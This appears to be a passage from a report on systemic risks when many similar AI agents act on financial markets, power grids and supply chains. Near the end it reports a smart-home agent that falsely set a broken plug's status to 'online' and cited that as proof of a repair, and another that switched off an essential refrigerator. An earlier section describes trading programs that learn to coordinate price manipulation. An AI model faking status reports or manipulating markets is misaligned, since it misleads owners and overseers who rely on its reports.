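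The cause is a learning pattern called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and nobody else withdraws. Staying then pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. After each round in which it stays, a program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Five defaults in a row lower a correct estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 for withdrawing. Such a run begins in about one round in 3,000, so it will almost certainly occur during training.

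From then on the program usually withdraws, so it gets little new evidence that staying is better. Its random trials also become rarer, falling from every round at the start to fewer than one in a hundred at the end. Other investors make the problem worse, because a default hits everyone who stayed in that round and pushes many programs towards withdrawing at the same time. Each program that starts withdrawing also lowers the payoff for the rest.

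The strength of the effect must depend on the settings. If the programs moved their estimates by a hundredth instead of a tenth, it would take 47 defaults in a row to mislead them in this example. A developer could also correct the error by letting the programs learn from the payoffs of investors who stayed. The experiment therefore identifies a fault to look for in trading programs that learn from their own results, but it does not show that all of them have it.

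The language models' disagreement is surprising because they were 30 copies of one model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the copies' written reasoning, and found that copies that predicted the others would stay also stayed, while those that assumed the worst, or put the odds at even, withdrew. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the reasoning. So a monoculture does not guarantee identical actions, at least where the problem has no single right answer. Partial withdrawals are less severe than a full run, but they make it hard for a fund manager to know how much cash to hold.

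Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy made the copies more consistent. They all predicted that the others would withdraw if readings fell below some threshold, and in one trial 14 stayed and 16 left only because their readings fell on different sides of it. Some copies identified the puzzle as what economics textbooks call a "global game". A real run on a fund would not come with such a clear description, so the language models may have done better here than they would in practice.

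Anand and colleagues' summary of this research, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), cites an estimate that machine learning already drives 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Meng and Chen give 60–80% for algorithmic trading of all kinds, citing research from 2011 and 2014. Much of the volume behind these figures may therefore come from older fixed-rule programs, to which the hot stove effect doesn't apply.

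### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

The language models in the fund experiment had to predict what others would do. Investors in many markets have a different reason to act alike, because they can see others' past decisions.

Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy a share, and each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The first two buy. The third investor's tip is unfavourable, but the first two probably had favourable tips, so she can reasonably ignore her own and buy. The fourth investor therefore learns nothing about her tip from her purchase, and he faces the same choice she did. Everyone after him may buy too, even if most of their tips are unfavourable. Economists call this an information cascade, which is one form of herding.

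In a Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on private information than people had. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Information cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% of the professionals' decisions.

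Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But copying is sometimes profitable, as it was for the third investor above, and Hansen and Lee found that they could induce the models to herd by explicitly instructing them to maximise profit. A company that sells trading software is likely to give it that instruction. In his discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu notes that the effect could in principle go either way, since a program may lack human biases or may have absorbed them.

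The experiment also tests only one source of correlated behaviour. An agent that ignores the crowd offers no protection if its private information comes from the same model or news feed as everyone else's. The traders that Ross and colleagues simulated did not need to copy one another to make the same mistakes, because they all read the same misleading comments.

Language models behave less predictably in simulated markets that give them more freedom. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a wide variety of outcomes when they trade an asset, and concludes that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form. Results from tightly controlled experiments, where models choose between following a tip and following the crowd, may not carry over even to other simulations.

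### AI traders that exploit trend followers

So far the AI investors have caused trouble by accident. Some learning programs find that they can profit from creating instability.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two simulation studies that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. In both, several Q-learning programs act as speculators that receive information about an asset's true value. If they all trade on it at once, they compete away most of the profit. In the first study, the programs often learned to trade less aggressively without communicating. This increased their profits but made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

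The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When the market had little random trading, each program learned that aggressive trades would push the price past a certain point and make the others trade aggressively in return. When there was a lot of random trading, bad experiences led the programs to give up aggressive trades altogether, a bias related to the hot stove effect. This bias raised the programs' profits, but it lost money for the investors in the fund experiment.

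The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. It also gives the speculators a more advanced planning algorithm that accounts for how a trade now will affect the market later. If good news raises the true value of a share from 100 to 110, a simple speculator buys until the price reaches 110. The planning programs keep buying, which attracts the trend followers, and the price climbs to, say, 120. The programs then sell to the trend followers, and the price drops back to 110. Goldstein reports that the programs learn to coordinate both the buying and the selling with no communication and no explicit intent to manipulate the market. In his slides, he calls the sell-off a crash-like reversal.

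The scheme works only if there are trend followers to buy at the inflated price and few enough informed speculators for each to affect it. The model also limits how much other traders can bet against the bubble. In a large market with many well-funded sceptics, there might be nobody for the programs to exploit. In a small market, the result gives regulators a reason to examine trading patterns as well as messages between traders, because programs that coordinate through prices leave no messages.

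### A model of AI wealth management

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated apps that use language models to manage people's savings, a part of the market where monoculture seems especially likely. The simulated apps follow rules instead of running language models, but their opinions are about as correlated as Ross and colleagues' findings imply for real ones.

The simulation starts from the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days. Each client has an agent that forms opinions about the stocks, chooses a portfolio, applies a risk check and trades. The trades move prices according to the square-root rule. Part of each opinion is common to all models, part is specific to the model provider and part is specific to the client. The providers' market shares come from real chatbot usage, where the largest provider has 80.5%. Half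 of the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves.

Kohli measures forced selling by isolating the price changes that the agents cause and looking at their effect on the whole market over five days. When the agents managed 1% of the market, the resulting fall exceeded about 0.6% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market, and to 2.2% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the risk.

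Kohli compared the always-on agents with a slower adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. The agents caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much forced selling as the slower adviser, but the margin of error is wide. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

Concentration among model providers, by contrast, did not increase market-wide selling. Kohli attributes this to the agents' opinions being mostly about which shares to hold. If they all come to prefer one company to another, they sell the second to buy the first, and little money leaves the market. The risk checks, however, make them sell everything at once. This result partly follows from how he built the model. If real AI advisers often told clients to leave the stock market, their shared opinions could cause market-wide selling too.

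Using many providers limits the damage when one provider's model goes wrong, but not when false information reaches all of them. Kohli gave the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when the provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40% and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false view reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether or not the providers were concentrated.

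The remedies that acted on the risk checks and the timing of trades worked best.

| Remedy | Change in forced selling (Kohli) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Strong random variation in each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-check settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
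| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and the cap took effect on 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when Kohli used it alone. Random variation in opinions backfired because it made the agents trade far more, which cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year.

The best remedy depended on the type of risk check. When all the agents sold in response to volatility, varying their settings cut forced selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. When they all sold after losses, slower trading cut forced selling by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

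Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding, in which many clients rush to buy or sell the same few shares. His figures only weakly support this. Ten equal providers reduced one measure of crowding by 5% (±3) when agents traded heavily on the providers' opinions, but the other changes, from −3% to +1%, were within the margin of error. Tailoring opinions more closely to each client reduced the same measure more, by 10–15%.

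The selling loop is weak in this model. Even with the linear price rule and risk checks for every agent, the loop gain reached only about 0.06, which would deepen a fall by about 6%. Kohli also built an index to forecast forced selling from the agents' total trades, and leaving out the loop gain made it no less accurate. Most of the damage therefore comes from agents reacting together to the same outside shock, which is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade. Varying the settings helps so much because it spreads out the first reaction, leaving little for the loop to amplify.

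### What simulated markets can show

Goldstein argues that simulations of AI traders are more credible than laboratory experiments with people, because people may act differently when they know they are in an experiment, while a program's behaviour doesn't depend on that knowledge. This is a fair point about simple programs such as Q-learning, but it is weaker for language models, some of which identified the fund experiment as a textbook problem. Even if a program behaves the same way everywhere, it faces a different market outside the simulation.

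The most obvious difference is that in a simulation, a rule chosen by the researcher determines how far each sale moves the price. When Kohli replaced the square-root rule with a linear one and gave every agent a risk check, forced selling at a 5% market share rose from 1.4% to 3.1%, and it exceeded 10% at a 20% share. Both rules are simplifications, and neither describes well how buyers withdrew and returned within minutes during the Flash Crash.

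Other investors are often missing from these models too. Kohli's model has no traders who spot forced selling and buy the cheap shares, which would shrink the falls, or who see it coming and sell first, which could deepen them. His replays of past crises have the same problem, because they assume that everyone else would have traded exactly as they did at the time. With agents managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash became 8.6 percentage points deeper. The low point of the 2008 crisis became 1.5 points shallower, because the agents had sold early and bought back before prices hit bottom.

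Learning is also easier in a simulation. A Q-learning program can play half a million rounds against the same opponents, but a real fund would run out of money before then, and its competitors would change their strategies in the meantime. Firms can train their programs on simulated markets first, but the programs will not learn about anything the simulation left out.

Simulations are more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting the size of a crash. Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated price shocks and clients, so only the remedy differed. The combined remedy reduced forced selling by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions he tried. The finding that varied settings and slower trades help is therefore much more reliable than the 8.6-point figure for 2020.

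Data from real markets have a different weakness, because outsiders cannot see who uses which algorithm. Meng and Chen tried to address this with 99.5 million holdings that American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. They estimate that AI use amplifies extreme losses by 18–54%. But they infer how many managers use AI largely from how similar the holdings have become, and holdings can converge for other reasons, such as many managers favouring the same large companies. The reports are also quarterly, so they cannot show a loop that runs for 20 minutes or five days.

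Regulators are better placed to measure this. After the 2010 flash crash, they could pick out one firm's sell orders among those of the roughly 250 firms that traded the E-mini in that hour. With similar records for AI advisers, they could measure how much clients sell the day after volatility jumps, and whether clients of always-on services sell closer together in time than clients of advisers that review portfolios on different days.

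## Electricity grids: devices, batteries and operators

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers use from one moment to the next. Conventional power stations use heavy spinning generators that turn in step across the whole grid. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). If customers draw less, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

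Grid frequency is practically the same in Lisbon and Warsaw, and a device can measure it at any wall socket. A small device can therefore help balance a continent's grid without a message from a control room, but millions of devices may also react to the same signal at once. A home battery that switches from charging at 4 kilowatts to discharging at 4 kilowatts changes the balance by 8 kilowatts, which no operator would notice. If 125,000 batteries do this in the same second, the change is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. Operators hold reserves against the loss of a power station, but they may not know that 125,000 households have bought batteries with the same setting.

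### Solar inverters with one threshold

Germany once required generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar systems, to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The German standards body FNN warned in its *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) that a large disturbance could therefore remove much of the country's solar output at once.

The threshold was meant to shut down solar systems when a fault cuts their neighbourhood off from the main grid, because otherwise the wires would stay live and endanger people. An unusual frequency is a sign of such a fault. But *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, warns that a single frequency threshold shared by many units can endanger the whole interconnected system.

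Suppose a surplus of 1,000 megawatts pushes the frequency up to 50.2 hertz while rooftop systems are producing 10,000 megawatts. Removing 1,000 megawatts would restore the balance, but all the rooftop systems switch off. The surplus becomes a deficit of 9,000 megawatts, and the frequency falls sharply. Other small generators were set to disconnect at 49.5 hertz, which NS Energy describes as a further risk. If the frequency fell that far, their disconnection would deepen the deficit.

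The remedy was to make solar systems respond gradually. If solar output falls by 5% for every tenth of a hertz above 50.2, the 10,000 megawatts in the example drop by 1,000 at 50.4 hertz, which removes the surplus. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that inverters (the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid) now reduce their output continuously and switch off in stages at different frequencies. This has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has helped to steady the frequency in some disturbances. Germany applied new rules to new systems from April 2011, but about 400,000 older ones needed a retrofit, according to NS Energy.

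Engineers could foresee this danger because the threshold was written in a rule, and anyone who knew the rule and the amount of solar power could calculate the worst case. A learned controller may also switch suddenly at some threshold, but nobody has written it down, so the owner has to find it by testing. Copies of the controller will have the same threshold.

### Data centres that left the grid together

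At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand soon dropped off the grid. The data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

Automatic switches at the two ends of the line kept trying to reconnect it, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt made the voltage dip again. It dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for more than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection worked correctly each time.

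Many of the data centres had a rule that typically moved them to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. If the switches had waited a little over a minute between attempts, this rule would not have operated, because no three dips would have fallen within a minute. However, a longer wait also delays reconnection after faults that clear by themselves. NERC asks utilities to consider this kind of sudden loss when they choose the settings.

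The grid coped with the sudden loss of demand. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value, and operators lowered it by switching off voltage-support equipment. NERC was concerned mainly because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not for the loss of so much demand at once.

A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service and 2,970 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. These preliminary figures come from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. It measured a total fall in demand of about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves.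 PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, within the 30 that the standard allows.

The main loss in 2024 was a common-cause failure, because many data centres applied the same rule to the same dips. The 2026 event also included a cascade, in which each megawatt of the first wave led to about 0.37 megawatts in the second. If that ratio had been close to 1, many more data centres could have followed.

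Every data centre successfully protected its own computers, but PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu says that the data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs electrical systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, blames poor coordination. He says that the industry copied its designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together, and that their rule for counting voltage dips did not account for how utilities reconnect lines. The timing of the third dip in 2024 supports his explanation for that year. For 2026, PJM describes a single fault before the first wave of disconnections, so Bernabeu's explanation is more plausible than a rule that disconnects sites after three dips.

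### Batteries that follow the price

Inverters and backup systems react to physical signals in a fraction of a second. Many home batteries react to hourly prices, which leaves more time but creates a similar danger. If electricity is cheapest at 3 a.m., every battery on a street may charge then, and the street's transformer may have to carry more power than it ever did in the evening.

Most simulations predict this, but Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, argues that they leave out an important step. When millions of batteries charge in the cheapest hour, their demand raises the wholesale price in that hour, and it becomes cheaper for some of them to charge at another time. This is the price feedback described earlier for markets, but here it opposes the initial movement instead of amplifying it. None of the 18 home battery simulations that Hirth reviewed included this feedback.

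He simulated a local grid of 100 German households, half with solar panels. Up to half of the households also had a battery that stored 8 kilowatt-hours and charged or discharged at up to 4 kilowatts. Each household paid the hourly wholesale price plus a fixed charge, and its software calculated the cheapest schedule using perfect forecasts for the month ahead. To link this grid to the national market, he assumed 190,000 identical local grids, with 9.5 million batteries and a combined battery power of 38 gigawatts. He used German data for 2025 to estimate how the wholesale price rises with net load, which is national demand minus wind and solar output.

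With few batteries, the local peak fell whichever way he treated prices, because the batteries charged when other demand was low and discharged in the evening. The results diverged once 15–20% of households had one. At 50%, which he calls full adoption, fixed prices raised the local import peak by 83% compared with no batteries. When demand could move the price, the same batteries lowered the peak by 6%. (He measures the peak as the average of the busiest 1% of hours in the year.)

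### How the price spreads out the charging

Hirth also gives a simple calculation for one winter night. Suppose national net load falls steadily to its lowest point and then rises at the same rate, *r*. The batteries first charge at the lowest point, where electricity is cheapest. This raises net load there, so they spread into the hours on either side until net load, and therefore the price, is flat across all the hours in which they charge. On a graph, their charging fills a triangle. If its height is *D*, the peak charging power of the whole country, its base is 2*D*/*r* hours and its area is *D*²/*r*. The area has to equal *E*, the energy that the batteries take in overnight, so

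*D* = √(*rE*).

With *r* = 3.9 gigawatts per hour and *E* = 76 gigawatt-hours, *D* is about 17 gigawatts, less than half of what the fleet could draw. Charging takes almost nine hours, compared with just over two at full power. Each local grid's share of the 17 gigawatts is 91 kilowatts. Other demand at that hour is 68 kilowatts, so the transformer carries 159 kilowatts, below its old evening peak of 169. With a fixed price, all 50 batteries on the street would charge at full power in the same hour and draw 200 kilowatts, bringing the total to 268 kilowatts.

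The steepness of the price curve does not appear in the formula for the peak because, as long as the price rises with net load at all, the batteries keep spreading out until the price is flat. A larger amount of stored energy raises the peak, but more powerful chargers do not unless the total stock of batteries is small.

The price feedback also made batteries behave less alike. At full adoption, the average correlation between two batteries' hourly behaviour fell from 0.88 to 0.54. With fixed prices, nearly every owner could profit by buying cheap power and selling it back later. The feedback narrowed the gap between cheap and expensive hours, so owners did this less and used their batteries more to store their own solar power. Storage of solar power depends on each household's panels and habits, so battery behaviour varied more between homes.

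A correlation of 0.54 is still high. By the formula for the variance floor, averaging over 50 such batteries reduces variation only about as much as averaging over two independent ones. The local peak fell anyway, because the batteries charged more gently and at hours when the transformer had spare capacity. Correlated behaviour can help a grid if it happens at a convenient time, so an operator cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the batteries are a problem.

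### Retailers, clusters and identical batteries

The lower peak depends on the assumption that electricity retailers anticipate when their customers' batteries will charge. A household on an hourly tariff usually learns its prices the day before, and they do not change when its battery starts to charge, so charging can affect those prices only if somebody anticipates it. A retailer that expects its customers to charge at 3 a.m. should bid for more electricity for that hour in the day-ahead auction, because otherwise it will have to cover the shortfall later at a price it cannot control. Its bid raises the 3 a.m. price before any battery starts charging. If retailers do not bid for the extra electricity, traders who notice the pattern can profit by doing so.

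Hirth assumes that retailers anticipate the total response correctly. They have a financial reason to try, but in a second paper, *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026), he mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate how electric cars respond to prices. Until someone does, the results for fixed prices may better indicate what happens on a street. The risk is greater with cars because they charge faster and store more. He found that when half of households charged a car according to the price, the local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with price feedback, after allowing for the extra electricity the cars use.

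Local clusters of batteries are an exception that better forecasting will not remove. Germany has one wholesale price for the whole country, so a wealthy suburb full of batteries barely affects the price it pays. If only half as many streets had batteries, with the same number on each, the national total would halve and each street's share of it would double. The local charging peak would then rise by a factor of √2, from 91 to about 128 kilowatts. With other demand, the transformer would carry 196 kilowatts, 16% above its old peak. If only one street in the country had batteries, the price it faced would be effectively fixed.

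New peaks also appeared in some other runs. When Hirth replaced his artificial household demand with measured demand, the import peak was higher than without batteries. But in his runs with price feedback, the increase never exceeded 25%, which he thinks most transformers could absorb.

Identical batteries can also flip back and forth between charging hours without ever settling. Once charging has made 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. equally cheap, if the 2 a.m. price then falls by a fraction of a cent, software that minimises the bill will move every battery to 2 a.m. Retailers who learn from this buy much more electricity for 2 a.m. the next day, which makes that hour more expensive, and all the batteries move to 3 a.m. This is another case of high gain combined with delay, because a tiny price difference moves the whole fleet and the correction comes a day late.

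Hirth calculated the balanced outcome directly and assumed that households would follow it, rather than simulating this flipping. Differences between batteries make that assumption more realistic, because owners with different costs or habits switch at different price gaps. If many owners buy the same AI system, those price gaps may vary less. His households also made no forecasting errors, so the simulation cannot show what happens when a shared model predicts the wrong cheap hour for everyone. A retailer could avoid the flipping by controlling its customers' batteries under contract, but a fault in its software would then affect all of them.

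### A new peak at 2 a.m.

Evidence from real homes looks less reassuring at first. Lopez Garcia and others studied 708 battery and solar installations in low-income households in Great Britain, randomly choosing which households to encourage. Electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. and most expensive from 4 to 7 p.m. In his review, Hirth reports that the average household's imports in this study came to peak at 2 a.m., about 40% above the old evening peak.

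The cheap period in this tariff began at the same time every day, however many batteries charged. In a third paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), Hirth notes that such tariffs behave like fixed prices, because the supplier sets them in advance and they do not respond to demand. The trial was also too small to move the wholesale price, since 708 batteries at 4 kilowatts each draw less than 3 megawatts. Charging costs the same at 2 a.m. as at 4 a.m., so the batteries probably started early because their software begins charging as soon as the cheap period opens.

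The two results therefore conflict very little. The British trial supports Hirth's prediction of new peaks under fixed prices, but it does not test his work on prices that respond. No field study in his reviews has tested responsive prices with enough batteries or cars to affect the market price. Five of the six field studies of electric cars that he lists found a new peak, including a Danish one with hourly market prices, but few households in the study areas had electric cars.

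The tariff matters more to a network planner than the battery. Where most customers have fixed cheap hours, the older simulations are a sound guide to the strain on local grids. Where prices follow the market and retailers anticipate how customers will respond, those simulations probably overstate the strain, as Hirth argues. His conclusion that price-responsive batteries may even relieve local grids is plausible, but it still rests on simulations.

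### The Iberian blackout

Voltage is another signal that devices share, but unlike frequency it varies from place to place. On 28 April 2025, voltage rose out of control in Spain, and continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the final report by a panel of 49 experts, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

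A power station can raise or lower the voltage around it by supplying or absorbing reactive power. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, and if it rises too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves. The grid then loses any of those generators that were holding the voltage down, and its lines carry less power. Both effects raise the voltage further, so more generators disconnect. The second wave of data centres in Virginia disconnected through a similar loop, although there the grid lost demand instead of generation.

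ENTSO-E attributes the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected or rapidly cut their output. The rules allowed generators to disconnect once the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid reached 435 or 440 kilovolts, which was too close to normal operation, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that instruments recorded 435.4 kilovolts at one of the substations where generation disconnected.

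Small devices also behaved alike on the day of the Iberian blackout. Manufacturers' data showed that high voltage caused many solar inverters to disconnect during parts of that day, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Small solar systems can be sensitive to high voltage even when transmission grid voltage is acceptable, so operators who monitor only the main lines may miss the problem.

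The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, and its last stage took only a few seconds. The times below come from Digital Substation, Modern Power Systems, the *Final report press briefing* (2026) and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32 | The first generators disconnect in Spain |
| 12:33:16.8 | Generation disconnects at another substation |
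| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The remaining direct-current lines to France disconnect |

Automatic systems had begun to cut off customers, the standard response when demand exceeds supply. This could not stop the collapse, because the original problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900, according to Digital Substation. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

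ENTSO-E does not list AI among the factors in the blackout, though a company involved may still have used an AI system. In October 2025 the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The blackout is evidence about fixed-rule automation, power stations and the people who ran them.

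The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal also weakens the idea that keeping people in control always makes a grid safer. Some voltage control was manual, so the system responded rather slowly to changes, according to *'Multiple factors' caused 2025 Spain and Portugal blackout, says report*. The automatic disconnections were faster than the manual control that might have prevented them. Operators in Ohio had about an hour to act in 2003, but nobody in Spain could have approved an action in the final seconds. An AI agent that needed even ten seconds to answer would also have been too late. It could have helped only earlier, for example by warning that too few power stations were able to hold the voltage down. ENTSO-E says the solutions it recommends already exist.

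### Tests of AI agents on broken grids

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do an operator's work when there is time for it. Rojas and colleagues built an agent called GridDebugAgent on GPT-4o, already an old model when they published in 2026. The agent examines a simulated grid and can adjust generators, switch lines or reduce customers' supply. After each change, it recalculates the power flows and checks whether any voltage or line is still outside its limits. In one example, the loss of a line left the voltage 7% and 9% too high at two points. The agent lowered the settings of two generators, recalculated the power flows and found no remaining violations.

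They gave it 39 scenarios on three standard test grids, and it fully repaired 17. The success rate fell as the grids grew.

| Test grid | Repaired by GPT-4o in one attempt | Repaired by GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| 30 nodes | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| 57 nodes | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

Even incomplete repairs often reduced violations, and the total fell from 497 to 237. The comparison in the middle column rather favours the agent, because that version of GPT-4o had to propose one action without seeing any calculation. The comparison shows the combined benefit of tools and repeated attempts, but not the benefit of each alone. The agent often ran out of steps on the largest test grid, and a national grid has thousands of nodes. The score counts only violations, so it doesn't penalise an agent for disconnecting more customers than necessary.

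Rojas and colleagues judged success by recalculating the grid's state rather than relying on the agent's own report. *RestoreBench* (2026), a newer test of similar repairs, takes the same precaution. In its two-agent version, one agent diagnoses the fault, another tests a remedy on a copy of the grid, and the simulation software reports the result.

Choosing the right tool is an easier task. In *Grid-Mind*, Shamseldein (2026) tested an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large customer can safely connect to the grid. Using DeepSeek-V3, the agent picked the correct tool in 84% of 50 scenarios on a 118-node grid. These connection studies can take months or years, so an engineer has time to catch an error.

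### Agents that look after a home

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine language models on a smaller job, running a home before, during and after a power cut. The home's devices were simulated, but its control software was real and is popular with households. Before the cut, the agent was supposed to charge an electric car to serve as a backup battery. During the cut, it had to keep essential devices running, and afterwards it had to return everything to its earlier state. Every run included at least one faulty device. The faults varied between runs, and the agent had four hours' warning, one hour's or none.

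With the original instructions, the agents repaired from 20% of faults (gpt-5-nano) to 96% (deepseek-v4.1-flash). The nine models included no flagship from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so these figures do not show what the best systems of 2026 could do.

When a television plug failed to reconnect after the power returned, gpt-5-mini sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online", then used that status as proof that the plug worked. A false status for a television does little harm, but the same action could hide a dead medical device from its owner and from any program that relies on the status. gpt-5-mini repaired 81% of faults on average, so a good score did not rule out such behaviour. In another run, gpt-oss-20b switched off the refrigerator, which was labelled as essential.

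The researchers also used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions, and most agents then saved more of the car's battery but served essential devices less well. With qwen3.8-27b, the charge left when power returned rose from 20% to 28%, while the share of essential demand met fell from 84% to 62%. With gpt-oss-20b, the share of faults repaired fell from 37% to 4%. A supplier that sent such a revision to all its customers would change the priorities of every home's agent at once.

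All of these tests measure how competently one agent handles one simulated grid or home, not how a fleet of agents would affect the grid they share. Agents that score well could even make matters worse for that grid. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez reward an agent for charging the car as much as possible before a power cut. If a storm warning reached a million homes and each agent immediately began charging a car at 11 kilowatts, demand would rise by 11,000 megawatts, perhaps on a grid that was already short of power. After the cut, agents that promptly restored every device would bring all that demand back at once. NERC already asks utilities to agree on limits to how fast large customers reconnect, but no such agreement covers household agents.

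Random delays could spread out the load, and an independent meter could catch a false status report. Researchers could test whether a fleet needs these safeguards by sending the same warning to a thousand simulated homes with different cars and habits, adding up the demand minute by minute, and scoring the agents on that total as well as on each home.

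## Supply chains, road traffic and vehicle fleets

Supply chains react far more slowly than power grids. A shop that orders more beer today may wait two weeks for it, and the brewery may take even longer to notice that demand has changed. Orders can overshoot for months because of the same combination of delay and gain that makes batteries overshoot within seconds.

### How orders grow along a supply chain

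Suppose a shop sells about 100 cases of beer a week and waits two weeks for each delivery. It forecasts demand by averaging its last five weeks of sales, and it aims to have two weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. One week it happens to sell 110 cases. It orders 110 to replace them, and because its average has risen by 2, it orders another 4 to build up its stock. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders only 96.

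The wholesaler receives an order for 114 cases and doesn't know that customers bought only 110. If it follows the same rule, it orders about 120. The distributor then orders about 127, and the factory brews 138. Customers bought 10 extra cases and the factory brewed 38 extra, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

For a delivery time (or lead time) of *L* periods and an average over *p* periods, the shop's order is (1 + *L*/*p*) times its latest sales, minus *L*/*p* times its sales *p* periods earlier. If sales in different periods are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

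(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) proved in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* that the ratio is at least this large. It can be larger because many companies also adjust their safety stock as their estimate of the uncertainty changes. With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is 2.12, so the typical swing in orders is 46% larger than in sales.

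The shop's mistake is to treat a random busy week as a sign that future demand will be higher. If it knew that its sales were independent from week to week, it could reorder what it sold, and the ratio would be 1. A forecaster that can tell chance from a real trend could remove much of the problem. One that only reacts faster would make it worse, because averaging sales over two weeks instead of five raises the ratio from 2.12 to 5.

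Chen and colleagues also extended their model to longer chains, with and without shared information about customer demand. The table gives the variance of the factory's orders divided by the variance of customer demand when four stages each follow the ordering rule above and average over five weeks.

| Lead time at each stage | Each stage forecasts from the orders it receives | Every stage forecasts from customer sales |
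|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 37.7 | 9.3 |
| 1 week | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Sharing sales data greatly reduces the swings but doesn't remove them, because every stage still adjusts its stock whenever the average moves. Halving the lead time reduces them even more in this example. AI can shorten the part of the lead time that people spend approving and placing orders, but not the time the lorry takes to deliver them.

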